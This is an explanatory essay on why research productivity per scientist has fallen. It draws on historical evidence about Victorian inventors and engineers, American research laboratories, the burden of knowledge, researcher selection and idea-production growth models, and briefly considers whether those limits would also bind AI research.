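Research productivity might also fall because fields have become too large. Clancy describes a 2021 study by Chu and Evans, which calculated, for ten fields, the chance that a new paper would ever be among the 0.1% most cited in its field, even for a single year. The chance was above 0.1% in small fields, where newcomers regularly displaced the leading papers, but below 0.1% in the largest fields. Chu and Evans also found that as a field grew, more of its 50 most cited papers kept their places from one year to the next.

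Such results could mean that new discoveries are smaller, or that citation habits differ in large fields. A researcher who faces thousands of new papers a year may cite the few classics that every colleague knows, however good the new work is. Older scientists, who make up a growing share of the profession, may prefer the papers they read early in their careers. Because most fields grow every year, the effect of a field's size is also hard to separate from other changes over time.

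The cause of the decline in productivity per scientist matters for forecasts. If the remaining problems are harder, every additional researcher faces them, whatever the size of the field. If the cause is crowding, adding people to a large field would achieve little, but the same people might achieve more in several smaller ones.

Inventors have less reason than academics to cite classics or please senior colleagues, so Clancy also looked at which scientific papers American patents cite. Among patents that cite any papers, the average number of citations to papers from the previous five years fell from about 4 around 2000 to under 3.5 by 2015. The number of new papers grew over those years, so inventors were using a shrinking fraction of recent science.

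## Victorian inventors compared with modern research teams

Comparisons between Victorian inventors and modern research teams often count only the most famous inventors of one period but everyone who does research in the other, so the result depends on how many forgotten Victorians are included. In Victorian Britain, a few inventors, each working alone, seem to have produced the railway, the telegraph and cheap steel. Today millions of people do research, mostly in teams, and productivity grows no faster. Taken literally, this comparison implies that research productivity has fallen several thousandfold, whereas Bloom and colleagues found a 41-fold fall for the United States since the 1930s.

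### Who became famous

MacLeod and Nuvolari's *The Pitfalls of Prosopography* (2006) counts 383 inventors born between 1650 and 1850, all of them men, in the first edition of the Dictionary of National Biography, a Victorian reference work on notable Britons. The largest group, 169, were born between 1751 and 1800, which means many of them were old or dead when Victoria became queen in 1837.

About 8,300 people obtained British patents between 1751 and 1852, and the dictionary includes only about one in forty of them. It also includes 151 inventors who never took out a patent, among them Joseph Lister, who introduced antiseptic surgery.

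Inventors' chances of fame depended partly on how many patents they held and partly on their field. The dictionary has entries for 24 of the 54 people with more than ten patents, but for only 70 of the roughly 6,100 with just one. Scientific instruments, clocks and photographic equipment account for only 2% of patents but 13% of the dictionary's inventors. Clothing accounts for 4% of patents but none of the inventors. The editors even left out Augustus Applegath, who held 15 patents, mostly for machines that transformed newspaper printing. Across 21 fields, MacLeod and Nuvolari found no correlation between a field's share of patents and its share of famous inventors.

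Modern reference books favour much the same generations. *Human capital, knowledge and economic development* (Khan, 2017) covers 439 "great inventors" from 1750 to 1930, drawn mainly from recent biographical dictionaries. Its tables imply that about 4.4 of them a year made their first invention between 1852 and 1870, 3.7 a year between 1871 and 1890, and only 1.2 a year after that. Meanwhile, patents rose from several hundred a year to several thousand after a reform in 1852 cut the fees, according to *The Rise of the Engineer* (Hanlon, 2022).

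The reform that made patents cheaper surely attracted smaller ideas, but it can't explain why great inventors became scarcer forty years later. The later inventions may really have been less important, or historians may find it harder to single out inventors who worked for large companies. We can't tell which from a count of famous names.

### The people behind the inventors

Inventors also depended on craftsmen who left little trace. Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011), in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, divide the people who drove innovation into major inventors, "tweakers" who improved and debugged existing inventions, and "implementers" who built, installed and maintained the machines. James Watt complained in 1765 that the metalwork was the main obstacle to building his steam engines. He later relied on John Wilkinson, who could bore cylinders accurately,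 and on gifted employees such as William Murdoch.

Meisenzahl and Mokyr studied the careers of 759 mechanics and engineers born between 1660 and 1830. Each had made at least a small invention, yet 40% never took out a patent. The share without a patent ranged from 19% in textiles to 65% among instrument makers, so patents are a much better record of invention in some trades than in others.

Inventors had good reasons to avoid patents, which were expensive and often not upheld by judges. Some relied on their reputation instead, or thought that useful knowledge should be free. Others kept their methods secret. John Braithwaite, who salvaged goods from sunken ships, kept his improved diving machine locked away.

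Patents probably understate how much inventors worked with others. Hanlon finds that only 10.7% of British patents between 1700 and 1849 name more than one inventor. But among the people in Meisenzahl and Mokyr's sample who owned a business at some point, 55% had partners, though some of those partners may have supplied only money. The evidence on training is stronger. Two-thirds of the people in the sample whose education is known had served an apprenticeship, and the best-known line of masters and apprentices ran from the lockmaker Joseph Bramah through Henry Maudslay to James Nasmyth. Many in the sample also published their work and joined public debates about technology.

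Most Victorian inventors remembered as working alone were the people who signed the patents for work they did with others. Some did work alone, but even they learned from others and needed skilled workers to turn their ideas into machines. Modern statistics would count many of those workers as R&D personnel, and some as researchers.

### Inventing becomes a profession

Inventing also changed from a sideline into an occupation. Hanlon traced 8,328 inventors through the British patent records from 1700 to 1849 and sorted them by the occupation they gave. In the mid-eighteenth century, most mechanical inventions came from manufacturers who improved the machines of their own trade. Hardly any patentees called themselves engineers before 1760, but engineers contributed to about 10% of patents in the first decade of the nineteenth century, 20% in the 1840s and 29% in the 1860s.

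Civil engineering went through a similar change. When Parliament chose Charles Labelye to build Westminster Bridge, the most expensive British infrastructure project of the early eighteenth century, he had never worked on a major project. Hanlon found that such newcomers led about 75% of major projects between 1600 and 1760, but only about 35% between 1760 and 1830.

Engineers averaged 2.07 patents each, compared with 1.52 for all inventors, and worked in a wider range of technologies. Their patents also seem to have been better. After the reform of 1852, keeping a patent in force beyond three years cost £50, more than an average worker earned in a year, and owners paid the fee for only 18% of patents. Owners were 4.6 percentage points more likely to pay it for an engineer's patent than for one by a gentleman, merchant or other inventor outside manufacturing. For manufacturers' patents, the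 difference was only 1.4 points.

To test whether the ablest inventors simply chose to become engineers, Hanlon followed people who changed occupation. Bramah, for example, first patented as a cabinet maker in 1778 and as an engineer in 1795. He then obtained eleven more patents, for inventions including a beer pump, a fountain pen and a machine for numbering banknotes. On average, inventors obtained 0.25 more patents a year once they called themselves engineers, a large increase relative to the average of 0.32.

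Part of that increase is an artefact of the records, which show someone becoming an engineer only in a year when that person obtains a patent. The first year as an engineer therefore always includes a patent. Without that year, the increase is 0.07 patents a year, and Hanlon puts the true effect between the two figures. Inventors may also have begun to call themselves engineers because their inventions were already succeeding. The comparison makes it unlikely that talent explains the whole difference, but the effect of the profession itself could be small.

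Engineers' higher output also had little direct effect on the total number of patents. If the engineers of the 1840s had patented only as often as other inventors, Britain would have had about 6% fewer patents. The number of inventors changed much more as progress sped up. Hanlon's data include about 650 people who patented between 1770 and 1789 and about 4,200 who did so between 1830 and 1849. That is growth of about 3% a year, roughly as fast as the number of researchers worldwide has grown in recent decades.

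Khan concludes that few of the important British inventors were engineers or scientists until late in the nineteenth century. This seems to contradict Hanlon, but Khan counts people with formal training, while Hanlon counts people who called themselves engineers, most of whom had learned on the job. Only 1% of Khan's great inventors who started before 1820 had studied engineering beyond school, compared with 25% of those who started between 1871 and 1890. Scientific training did not make much difference to output. Great inventors who started between 1852 and 1870 averaged 17.2 patents whether or not they had a scientific background.

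Both findings can be true, and together they suggest that Victorians could become productive inventors through practical experience and full-time work, without a university education.

### Growth per inventor in 1840 and today

These counts make it possible to redo the popular comparison for Britain. To see how much depends on the number of people, suppose first that productivity grew at the same rate in 1840 as it does now. If Britain has the OECD's average proportion of researchers, 1.1% of employment, its roughly 34 million workers include about 370,000 researchers. The number for 1840 depends on who counts as one:

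- Among MacLeod and Nuvolari's famous inventors, about 90 were between 30 and 60 years old in 1840, assuming that births were spread evenly within each half-century.
- Hanlon's records contain 4,469 people who patented between 1830 and 1849.
- Meisenzahl and Mokyr put the number of highly skilled mechanics, instrument makers and similar workers in the tens of thousands, say 50,000. But they also describe this group as the top 3% to 5% of the labour force. In 1840, when Britain had about seven million workers, even 3% would have been 210,000 people.

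| People counted in 1840 | Number | Fall in research productivity if growth was the same as now | Fall if growth was twice as fast as now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous inventors | 90 | 4,100-fold | 8,200-fold |
| Patentees | 4,469 | 83-fold | 166-fold |
| Skilled workers, low estimate | 50,000 | 7-fold | 15-fold |
| Skilled workers, high estimate | 210,000 | 1.8-fold | 3.5-fold |

The estimated fall in research productivity depends far more on whom one counts as a researcher than on the growth rate assumed for 1840. Doubling that growth rate only doubles the fall, while the choice of whom to count changes it by a factor of more than 2,000.

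The count of famous inventors is the least suitable for comparison with today's 370,000 researchers, because hardly any of them are famous. It should instead be compared with the number of Britons now working whom a biographical dictionary will one day call great inventors. If that number is also about 90, growth per famous inventor has not fallen.

Skilled workers are closer to modern researchers in that most are unknown, but they spent much of their time building and repairing things. The OECD counts researchers in full-time equivalents, so 50,000 skilled workers who devoted a tenth of their time to improvements would count as 5,000 researchers, close to the number of patentees. Most patentees were also part-time inventors, since nearly three-quarters of those between 1751 and 1852 obtained only one patent.

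With reasonable assumptions about working time, research productivity could have fallen by between about tenfold and a few hundredfold. It probably did fall, but a fall of several thousandfold comes from leaving nearly everyone out of the Victorian count. Even the 83-fold fall amounts to only about 2.4% a year since 1840, roughly half the American rate since the 1930s. Forecasters therefore shouldn't assume that research productivity has always fallen as fast as in the recent American data.

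The growth rate is also a flawed measure because it lags behind invention. Steam raised British productivity only after 1830, and by less than people once thought, according to work by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts cited in IMF (2025). Steam-powered industries were at first too small to affect the whole economy. Dividing growth by the number of inventors at the time would therefore make Watt's generation look unproductive, because growth was slow in the late eighteenth century, and would credit the inventors of 1840 with Watt's work.

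British growth also depends on ideas from other countries. Britain has about 3% of the world's researchers by the estimates above, so it presumably produces a small share of the world's new ideas and imports most of the ideas that raise its productivity. Dividing its growth by the number of its own researchers therefore makes them look more productive than they are.

Victorian Britain also imported ideas, including French methods of bleaching cloth and canning food. Hanlon found 10,559 inventors in French patent records for 1791 to 1843, more than in British records covering a century and a half. But Britain was then the world's leading innovator and probably owed a smaller share of its growth to foreign ideas than modern economies do. If so, excluding imported ideas from both periods would make the fall in research productivity steeper.

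### Acclaimed figures and the size of the population

In *Where's Today's Beethoven?*, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky compares the number of critically acclaimed scientists and artists with the size and education of the population, and finds that a disproportionate number lived long ago. His data rank people by acclaim. According to the *Supplement for Where's Today's Beethoven?*, Isaac Newton ranks first in physics, Charles Darwin ranks first in biology, and Beethoven and Mozart tie for first in Western music. Ancient Greece and the Europe of earlier centuries produced by far the most acclaimed ideas per person.

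Karnofsky considers three explanations for the slowdown in art and science. People in some past "golden age" may have been better at innovating. Critics may have "bad taste" and overrate old work. Or innovation may resemble mining, with people finding the most accessible ideas first and leaving harder ones for later generations. In *How artistic ideas could get harder to find*, Karnofsky prefers the mining explanation and expects both art and science to keep slowing down by default. But in *Reader reactions and update on Where's Today's Beethoven?*, Karnofsky conceded that the original essay had understated critics' bias, and that plenty of today's music is as impressive as Beethoven's but lacks the same standing.

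That concession matters for the arts, where critical opinion is almost the only measure of quality. Newton's laws are important whatever critics think. But ranking scientists by acclaim still favours people whose work has had centuries to enter textbooks, and historians of science rarely drop Newton to make room for someone recent.

Karnofsky's comparison and the Victorian one both exaggerate the decline because they rely on famous people. The Victorian comparison uses them to measure research effort, which leaves out most of the people who did the work, while Karnofsky uses them to measure output, which leaves out most recent achievements.

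Karnofsky's result also depends on the denominator, since the decline is much clearer relative to the number of educated people than to the whole population. If a country's population doubles and its educated share rises from 2% to 40%, it has 40 times as many educated people. If its output of great scientists only doubles, it will seem to have become 20 times worse at producing them.

Whether that conclusion is fair depends on how often exceptionally gifted people used to miss out on scientific careers. If most potential Newtons spent their lives as illiterate farm workers, mass education should have produced many more great scientists, and their absence needs explaining. If such people usually became scientists anyway, mass education would have added few more, and total population is the better denominator.

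Khan found that about a third of the great British inventors came from elite or professional families, which made up a far smaller share of the population. This suggests that Britain wasted a lot of talent. Yet George Stephenson, the railway pioneer, came from a working-class family, and apprenticeships helped others like him become inventors. Better education should have raised the number of good inventors, but perhaps by less than the growth in the number of graduates suggests.

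### From workshops to laboratories

American inventors became professionals later than British ones, and much more suddenly. In *Inventing Modern Invention*, Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2024) used half a million pages of patent yearbooks to study 1.6 million patents, which they linked to census records and surveys of industrial laboratories. Craftsmen dominated American invention throughout the nineteenth century. From about 1920, engineers working in teams overtook them within 20 years.

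In this account, the main cause was the industrial research laboratory. Companies in the German-speaking world developed the idea, and it spread quickly in the United States after the First World War, according to the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna. Inventors had collaborated mainly with relatives, but now they worked with colleagues. Labcompare's *Study* reports that they also took longer to learn their field and drew more on academic research. They probably worked in teams partly because each person had more to learn. Fewer women and immigrants took part in the new system, so it may have excluded some talented people whom the old system would have let in.

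The American figures from Bloom and colleagues begin in the 1930s, when this change was still under way. Official statistics cover laboratories better than workshops, so the figures probably overstate how much research effort has grown. If, for illustration, the statistics missed half of the research effort of the 1930s but cover almost all of it today, research effort has grown about 12-fold instead of 23-fold, and research productivity has fallen about 20-fold instead of 41-fold.

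Scientific teams have also grown, as Fanelli and Larivière's counts of co-authors showed. This might lower research productivity if large teams are less original. In a 2019 *Nature* article, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans concluded that large teams' work is less disruptive. They measured disruption with the index that Park and colleagues later made famous, so the problems with missing and lengthening reference lists apply here too. Teams may also choose their size to suit the task. A few people can propose a new theory, while testing it may take a particle accelerator and hundreds of physicists. In that case, splitting the large team into small ones would leave the theory untested without producing more new theories.

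The histories of Britain and the United States suggest that a new way of organising invention can raise growth. Philippon estimated that the yearly increase in TFP jumped in Britain around 1830, as engineers were becoming a major group of inventors, and in the United States around 1930, as research laboratories were taking over. This evidence is weak because there are only two cases, and steam and electricity were spreading at the same times. In France, engineers also patented more than other inventors, but their share of patents did not rise sharply before the mid-1840s. Hanlon suggests that this may help explain why Britain took the lead.

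### The engineer as a precedent for AI

Hanlon also compares the rise of the engineer with AI in an essay for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. Hanlon notes that growth theories usually assume a fixed way of producing new technology. Engineers changed it by specialising in invention, and AI might change it again. Hanlon offers the history only as a point of reference and warns that history does not repeat itself.

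In the model behind the comparison, an economy starts with no professional inventors. Workers occasionally discover something useful while making goods, and technology advances very slowly. Eventually people know enough for someone to earn a living by inventing full-time, provided that training is affordable and the law lets inventors profit from their ideas. Specialists are more productive inventors than people who discover things by accident, so growth accelerates and then settles at a higher rate.

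The higher growth rate in Hanlon's model lasts forever only because he builds on Romer's 1990 model, which Bloom and colleagues' evidence contradicts. If research productivity falls, the gain would fade unless research effort kept growing. Britain's research effort did keep growing, so the historical record can't show what the new profession would have achieved with a fixed number of engineers.

AI could resemble the engineer by making each researcher more productive, increasing the number of researchers, or both. The IMF similarly calls AI both a new method of invention and a technology with many uses. Hartog and colleagues prefer to compare AI with the research laboratory. According to Labcompare, they suggest that AI may make it easier to coordinate people's work, as laboratories did, and so change how groups invent.

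British engineers needed about a century to go from almost no patents to 29% of them, while American engineers and their laboratories took over in about 20 years. Neither precedent is a good guide to the speed of AI, because software can be copied, while engineers need years of training.

Meisenzahl and Mokyr's work on craftsmen is perhaps more useful to a forecaster. They argue that Britain led the world largely because it had so many people who could build, repair and improve machines, including machines invented abroad. Without such people, great inventors such as Leonardo da Vinci produced mere curiosities. If AI systems produce inventions faster than engineers, technicians or robots can build and adapt them, many of those inventions will be delayed, as Watt's engine was by the lack of an accurate cylinder.

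## Evidence from researchers' training, ability and institutions

Output per researcher can fall because the problems have become harder, or because the people working on them have changed. Today's researchers train for longer than their predecessors, come from a much larger share of the population, and depend on universities and funders that judge them partly by citation counts. Data on their ages, pay and careers give a rough idea of how much each change matters. This is important for forecasts because some of these handicaps would not affect an AI system.

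### The burden of knowledge

Each generation of scientists has to learn what earlier ones discovered before adding to it. As knowledge grows, newcomers must either study for longer or specialize in a narrower field. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Benjamin Jones (2008) looked for signs of this in American patent records.

In Jones's model, the amount an inventor has to learn is the breadth of their specialty multiplied by the depth of knowledge in it. If a subject doubles in depth, an inventor who wants to cover as much of it as before must learn twice as much. One who is willing to learn only 20% more can cover 60% of the previous breadth and will need colleagues for the rest. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico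 Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

If the theory is right, inventors should start later, specialise more and work in larger teams. Jones found all three trends in 2.1 million patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose 35% over the period, from 1.73 to 2.33. The chance that a lone inventor would switch fields between one patent and the next fell by about 6% per decade. Jones found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors on a website of public records. Among those who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade.

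Teams grew in all 36 of the technologies that Jones compared, and inventors became less likely to switch fields in 34 of them. But the inventors with known birth dates are not a random sample, and teams could have grown for other reasons, such as cheaper communication.

Comparing fields helps to rule out such alternatives. Jones measured a field's depth by counting the patents that a new patent cites, the patents those cite, and so on. In deeper fields, teams were larger and lone inventors switched fields less often. Drug patents listed an average of 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for patents on amusement devices. Surprisingly, inventors were about 29 years old at their first patent in nearly every field, regardless of its depth.

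Jones explains this by how people choose careers. If drug research took ten more years of study than toy design and paid no better over a lifetime, few people would choose it. So people study for about as long in every field, and specialise more in fields with more to learn. This is plausible, but Jones designed the model to fit the pattern, so the pattern can't also confirm it.

### What a later start can explain

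The best evidence on working lives comes from *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008), which covers Nobel prizewinners and the inventors of major technologies. The average age at which they began active careers rose from about 23 in 1900 to 31 in 2000, even after Jones allowed for the ageing of the population. They did not make up for the later start by achieving more in later life.

Jones also found that when the world wars interrupted people's training, they completed it afterwards, before making their discoveries. This suggests that the training was necessary, though a rigid rule that scientists need a doctorate could have had the same effect.

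If researchers retire at 65, starting at 31 instead of 23 cuts their careers from 42 years to 34 and their lifetime output by 19%. If the eight lost years would have been twice as productive as the rest, lifetime output falls by about a third. By comparison, American research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, a loss of nearly 98%.

Even these modest figures overstate the effect on research productivity, which is growth divided by research effort in the same period, not by the number of careers. A student who has not yet started work adds little to growth or research effort. A later start therefore leaves the ratio unchanged if every working year is equally productive, but lowers output per working year by 16% if the lost years would have been twice as productive as the others.

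Narrower expertise could matter more. If a patent took 35% more inventors in 1999 than in 1975 and was worth no more, output per inventor fell by a quarter in those 24 years. Over 70 years, the same trend would reduce it by a factor of 2.4. This estimate is rough because a larger team may produce a better patent or finish it sooner. Fort and colleagues also found that patents per research dollar rose over much the same period, which is hard to explain if growing teams lowered output. But specialists may miss ideas that someone with broader knowledge would have had, and that loss wouldn't show up in patent counts.

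In Jones's model, the burden of knowledge slows growth much as harder problems do. Each discovery gives the next generation more to learn, so the burden keeps growing as long as science advances. Forecasters who expect people to keep doing the research can therefore treat the two causes alike. The difference matters if AI systems do the research, because developers can train one model on the literature of every field and then copy it without further training.

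### The selection effect

Research employs a growing share of workers, so it may have had to take less able ones. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates how much this selection has lowered the average ability of researchers in the United States.

Ekerdt and Wu start with the National Survey of College Graduates, which asks people what they mainly do at work. They count scientists, engineers and people in related occupations as researchers if their answer is "research" or "development". They calculate the share of researchers in each occupation and apply these shares to census data going back to 1960. On this measure, researchers grew from 0.6% of the labour force in 1960 to 1.4% in 2017, while college graduates grew from about 10% to 37%. The share of graduates who do research fell from 5.6% to under 4%, so research expanded only because there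 were more graduates.

Nobody can observe ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay. If colleges used to admit mainly the most able people and now admit many others, graduates' ability should vary more than it once did, and so should their pay. Pay does vary more now, both among researchers and among other graduates.

People who move between research and other graduate work provide further evidence. They are presumably about equally suited to both, so their pay shows how someone on the margin of a research career compares with a typical researcher. Among people the survey followed from 2013 to 2015, movers earned about 6% less than those who stayed in research, but about 17% more than those who stayed in other graduate jobs. The marginal researcher therefore seems slightly less able than the average researcher, but more able than most graduates outside research.

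Ekerdt and Wu put these facts into a model in which people decide whether to go to college and then whether to do research. They fit the distribution of abilities to the number of researchers, the spread of pay and the earnings of movers. They estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 48.9% between 1960 and 2017, almost entirely because college expanded. People's choices after college slightly raised the average, because a smaller share of graduates went into research than before.

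Suppose college expands from the ablest 10 people in every 100 to 37 in every 100. For graduates' average ability to halve, the 27 newcomers must be, on average, less than a third as able as the first 10. For example, if the first 10 average 100 units of ability and the newcomers average 30, the average for all graduates falls to (10 × 100 + 27 × 30)/37, or about 49.

In an appendix dated July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) put the fall at 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. They also report evidence that does not depend on pay. Scientists and engineers among Americans first surveyed in 1997 had lower and more varied aptitude test scores than those among Americans first surveyed in 1979, while other workers' scores showed no such change. After adjusting for the year of the patent, inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations early in their careers than those who first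 patented in the 1980s. Ekerdt and Wu warn that inexperience or a growing burden of knowledge could also explain this gap. The 2024 draft cites a similar finding from Denmark, where the average IQ of new doctoral students fell substantially after a 2002 policy increased their number.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The estimate assumes that selection caused the whole increase in the spread of pay among graduates. But American pay has become more unequal for many reasons, and the spread also grew among workers without degrees, though by less. Judging by the sensitivity figures in the appendix, if a tenth of the increase among graduates had some other cause, the fall in ability would be about 44% instead of 53%. The model also treats the population's talents as fixed, so it leaves out any improvement from better schools.

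### A temporary cause of decline

The selection effect depends on the share of workers who do research, so it stops lowering productivity per scientist when that share stops rising, whereas problems can keep getting harder. If forecasters attribute the whole decline to harder problems, they will predict too little growth in the long run.

Ekerdt and Wu estimate the correction with a standard growth equation, in which long-run growth is higher if research productivity falls more slowly as technology advances. In an example from their conference slides (Ekerdt and Wu, 2025), they assume the population grows by 1% a year. Predicted long-run growth is then 0.58% a year without the selection effect and 1.08% with it, or 1.85 times as high.

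The factor of 1.85 is approximately the ratio of two annual growth rates, 2.6% for the number of researchers and 1.4% for research effort adjusted for ability. The second rate is lower because, in their calculation, average ability fell by about 1.2% a year. The 2024 draft puts that fall at 0.86% a year, which is 48.9% divided by 57 years without compounding, but the factor of 1.85 requires the compound rate. The draft also reports that the number of researchers rose sixfold, which would be 3.1% a year and would reduce the factor to 1.6. With the newer estimate of ability and 2.6% growth in researchers, the factor would be about 1.9.

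### Whether dividing by wages removes the effect

Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the graduate wage. This adjusts for weaker recruits only if graduates in general are as able as before, and Ekerdt and Wu estimate that they are less able.

Suppose people earn $1,000 a year for each unit of ability. A thousand researchers with 100 units each cost $100 million a year. Later, four thousand researchers with 50 units each cost $200 million. If the average graduate's pay has also fallen from $100,000 to $50,000, dividing spending by that pay gives a rise in research effort from 1,000 to 4,000, which is the same as the number of researchers. Dividing both years' spending by $100,000, the pay of someone with the original level of ability, gives a rise from 1,000 to 2,000.

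Bloom and colleagues allowed for this problem in a test that added one percentage point a year to wage growth, and found that research productivity fell 20-fold. The added growth is close to Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of 1.2% a year, so the 20-fold fall is roughly what remains after correcting for selection.

The correction also changes growth forecasts less if research productivity has fallen by 5.1% a year, as Bloom and colleagues estimate. Subtracting 1.2 points leaves a decline of 3.9% a year and raises predicted long-run growth by about 30% instead of 85%.

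### Incentives, funding and age

Scientists may also be finding less because their institutions steer them towards safe work. In *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives*, Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen argue that universities and funders have come to judge scientists by citations, which rewards small advances on established topics. Exploring a new idea is riskier, since it may fail or go unnoticed for years. If too few scientists take that risk, promising ideas never mature into breakthroughs, and science stagnates even though plenty remains to be discovered.

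An ageing workforce could make the problem worse. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, found that the quality of scientists' work declines steadily over their careers. Simple averages hide this decline because abler scientists publish for longer, so those still active late in life are unusually able. The University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* describes a study of 12.5 million scholars that also found a change with age, though the study relies partly on citation measures of disruption.

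Ageing alone is unlikely to explain much of the decline in productivity per scientist. If scientists over 50 produced half as much as younger ones, and their share of the profession doubled from 20% to 40%, average output would fall by only 11%.

The economists Myers and Tham note that researchers have long documented cases where scientists were denied resources for reasons that seem unrelated to their productivity. But economists have struggled to work out how much this slows science overall, and nobody has a good estimate of the total effect of funding and incentives.

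Citation counting can't explain the early part of the decline. Citation indexes came into use only in the 1960s, and Bloom and colleagues estimate that American research productivity had already fallen about fivefold between the 1930s and the 1960s. Research productivity has also fallen steeply in work on chips and corn, where company engineers depend much less on citations than academics do. Bad incentives may still have done serious damage in universities, but they can't be the main reason for a decline that also occurred in industry.

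A more direct test would give randomly chosen scientists long grants with few conditions. If they made many more important discoveries than comparable scientists with ordinary grants, the funding system would be holding science back. That would not show that the system caused the decline, because it might have held science back just as much in 1950. To test that, researchers would need to repeat the trials over several decades, or compare countries that changed their rules at different times. If output per scientist kept falling at the same rate under every set of rules, harder problems would be the better explanation.

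Comparing people at the same stage of their careers can separate ageing from other causes. In Ekerdt and Wu's patent data, recent inventors received fewer citations in their first ten years than earlier inventors did in theirs. This suggests that an ageing workforce is not the main problem, since ageing alone would leave young scientists as productive as young scientists used to be.

### The causes compared

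The largest estimates above are a 1.2-fold fall for later starts, 2.4-fold for larger teams and 2.1-fold for weaker recruits. Multiplied together, they would explain about a sixfold fall since the 1930s. Harder problems and unmeasured causes would have to account for the remaining sevenfold fall. About half of the yearly decline would then come from limits that apply mainly to people. The true share is probably smaller, because the estimates are generous and partly overlap.

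The last column of the table is a judgement based on how each cause works, since none of these studies tested AI systems.

| Cause | Best evidence | Size of the fall it could explain | Would it also bind AI researchers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder problems | Falling research productivity in chips and corn | Perhaps sevenfold or more, as the remainder | Yes |
| Later start to careers | Great inventors and scientists began at 31 in 2000, compared with 23 in 1900 (Jones) | At most about 1.2-fold | No, because developers can copy a trained model |
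| Narrower expertise and larger teams | 35% more inventors per patent in 24 years (Jones) | Up to 2.4-fold if the trend held for 70 years | Probably much less, because one model can learn many fields |
| Less able recruits | Pay, test scores and job moves (Ekerdt and Wu) | About 2-fold since 1960 | No, because copies of a model are equally able |
| Incentives to do safe work | Mostly argument, with little evidence on the overall effect | Unknown | Yes, if people reward AI systems for the same things |
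| Ageing workforce | Quality declines over scientists' careers (*Publish or Perish*) | Probably about 1.1-fold | No |
| Crowded fields | New papers rarely displace the leading ones in large fields | Unknown | Yes, and a flood of AI papers could make it worse |
| Slow spread of ideas between firms | Growth that firms' own patents don't explain has fallen since the 1990s | Probably small, since most of the decline came before 1980 | Yes, because it limits what happens after a discovery |

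## What growth models predict from the number of researchers

If harder problems explain much of the fall in research productivity, a forecaster needs to know how much harder they get with each advance, and how fast research effort will grow. Economists connect the two through an idea production function, an equation that relates new ideas to the number of researchers and the stock of existing ideas. A common version is

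growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

where A is the level of technology, S is the effective number of researchers and α is a constant.

The exponent β (beta) determines how fast research productivity falls as technology advances. If β is 3, each doubling of technology cuts growth per researcher to an eighth. If β is zero and λ is 1, the equation becomes Romer's model, in which research productivity never falls.

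The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by only 41%, because some teams pursue the same result and some steps can't start until others are finished.

### Steady growth and the size of β

For technology to grow at a steady rate, the gain from extra researchers must exactly offset the loss from harder problems. S^λ grows λ times as fast as S, and A^β grows β times as fast as A, so steady growth requires

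β × growth of A = λ × growth of S

or, dividing by β,

growth of A = λ × growth of S / β

With β = 3 and λ = 1, technology grows by 1% a year if the number of researchers grows by 3% a year. The formula uses the growth rate of the number of researchers, not the number itself. A country that doubles the share of its workers in research will grow faster for a while and end up richer, but its growth rate will gradually return to its earlier level. In the growth model from *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (October 2026), population growth also drives long-run growth, while saving and research intensity mainly affect the level of income.

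The formula can also be used to estimate β from past growth. Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1 and divide the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of technology. The table gives the estimates from their working paper. Its last column, 2^β, is the factor by which research effort would have to grow to keep the growth rate steady while technology doubles.

| Case | β | Research effort needed after technology doubles |
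|---|---|---|
| American economy | 3.4 (3.1 in the published version) | about 9 to 11 times as much |
| Transistors on a chip | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Corn | 4.5 to 7.2 | 23 to 147 times |
| Wheat | 3.7 to 6.8 | 13 to 111 times |
| American listed firms | 0.9 to 1.8 | 1.9 to 3.5 times |

Chips have by far the lowest β, even though their research productivity fell faster than the economy's, because they advanced so much faster. Dividing the yearly fall of about 7% by yearly growth of 35% gives a β of 0.2. For the economy, a fall of about 5% and TFP growth of about 1.5% give a β above 3. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept expanding chip research despite the falling returns because chips have so many uses.

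Part of the gap comes from the choice of unit. If each doubling of transistors makes a chip only 7% more useful, usefulness grows by about 3.5% a year while the transistor count grows by 35%, and the same research has a β of about 2 for usefulness. TFP is closer to a measure of usefulness, while a transistor count is a physical quantity. An estimate of β is therefore only good for forecasting progress in the unit used to estimate it.

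Past growth also shows only the ratio of λ to β, so a β of 3 with a λ of 1 fits the same steady growth as a β of 1.5 with a λ of 0.5. Ekerdt and Wu argue that some of the fall in research productivity came from recruiting less able people, which would make β lower.

### If only people do research

When the number of researchers stops growing, the growth rate of technology starts to fall. If it begins at 1% a year and β is 3, it drops to 0.5% after 33 years and to 0.25% after a century. Progress never stops, but technology takes 233 years to double, compared with 70 at a steady 1%.

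A shrinking number of researchers has a worse effect. Charles Jones showed in 2022 that technology then approaches a ceiling:

highest level of A = today's level × (1 + β × g/η)^(1/β)

Here g is today's growth rate and η is the rate at which the number of researchers shrinks. If both are 1% and β is 3, technology levels off 59% above today's level, and all future research adds up to a hundred years of today's effort. Jones uses the name "Empty Planet" for this outcome, in which living standards stagnate while the population vanishes. It is a real possibility, since women in rich countries have an average of 1.7 children, too few to replace the population.

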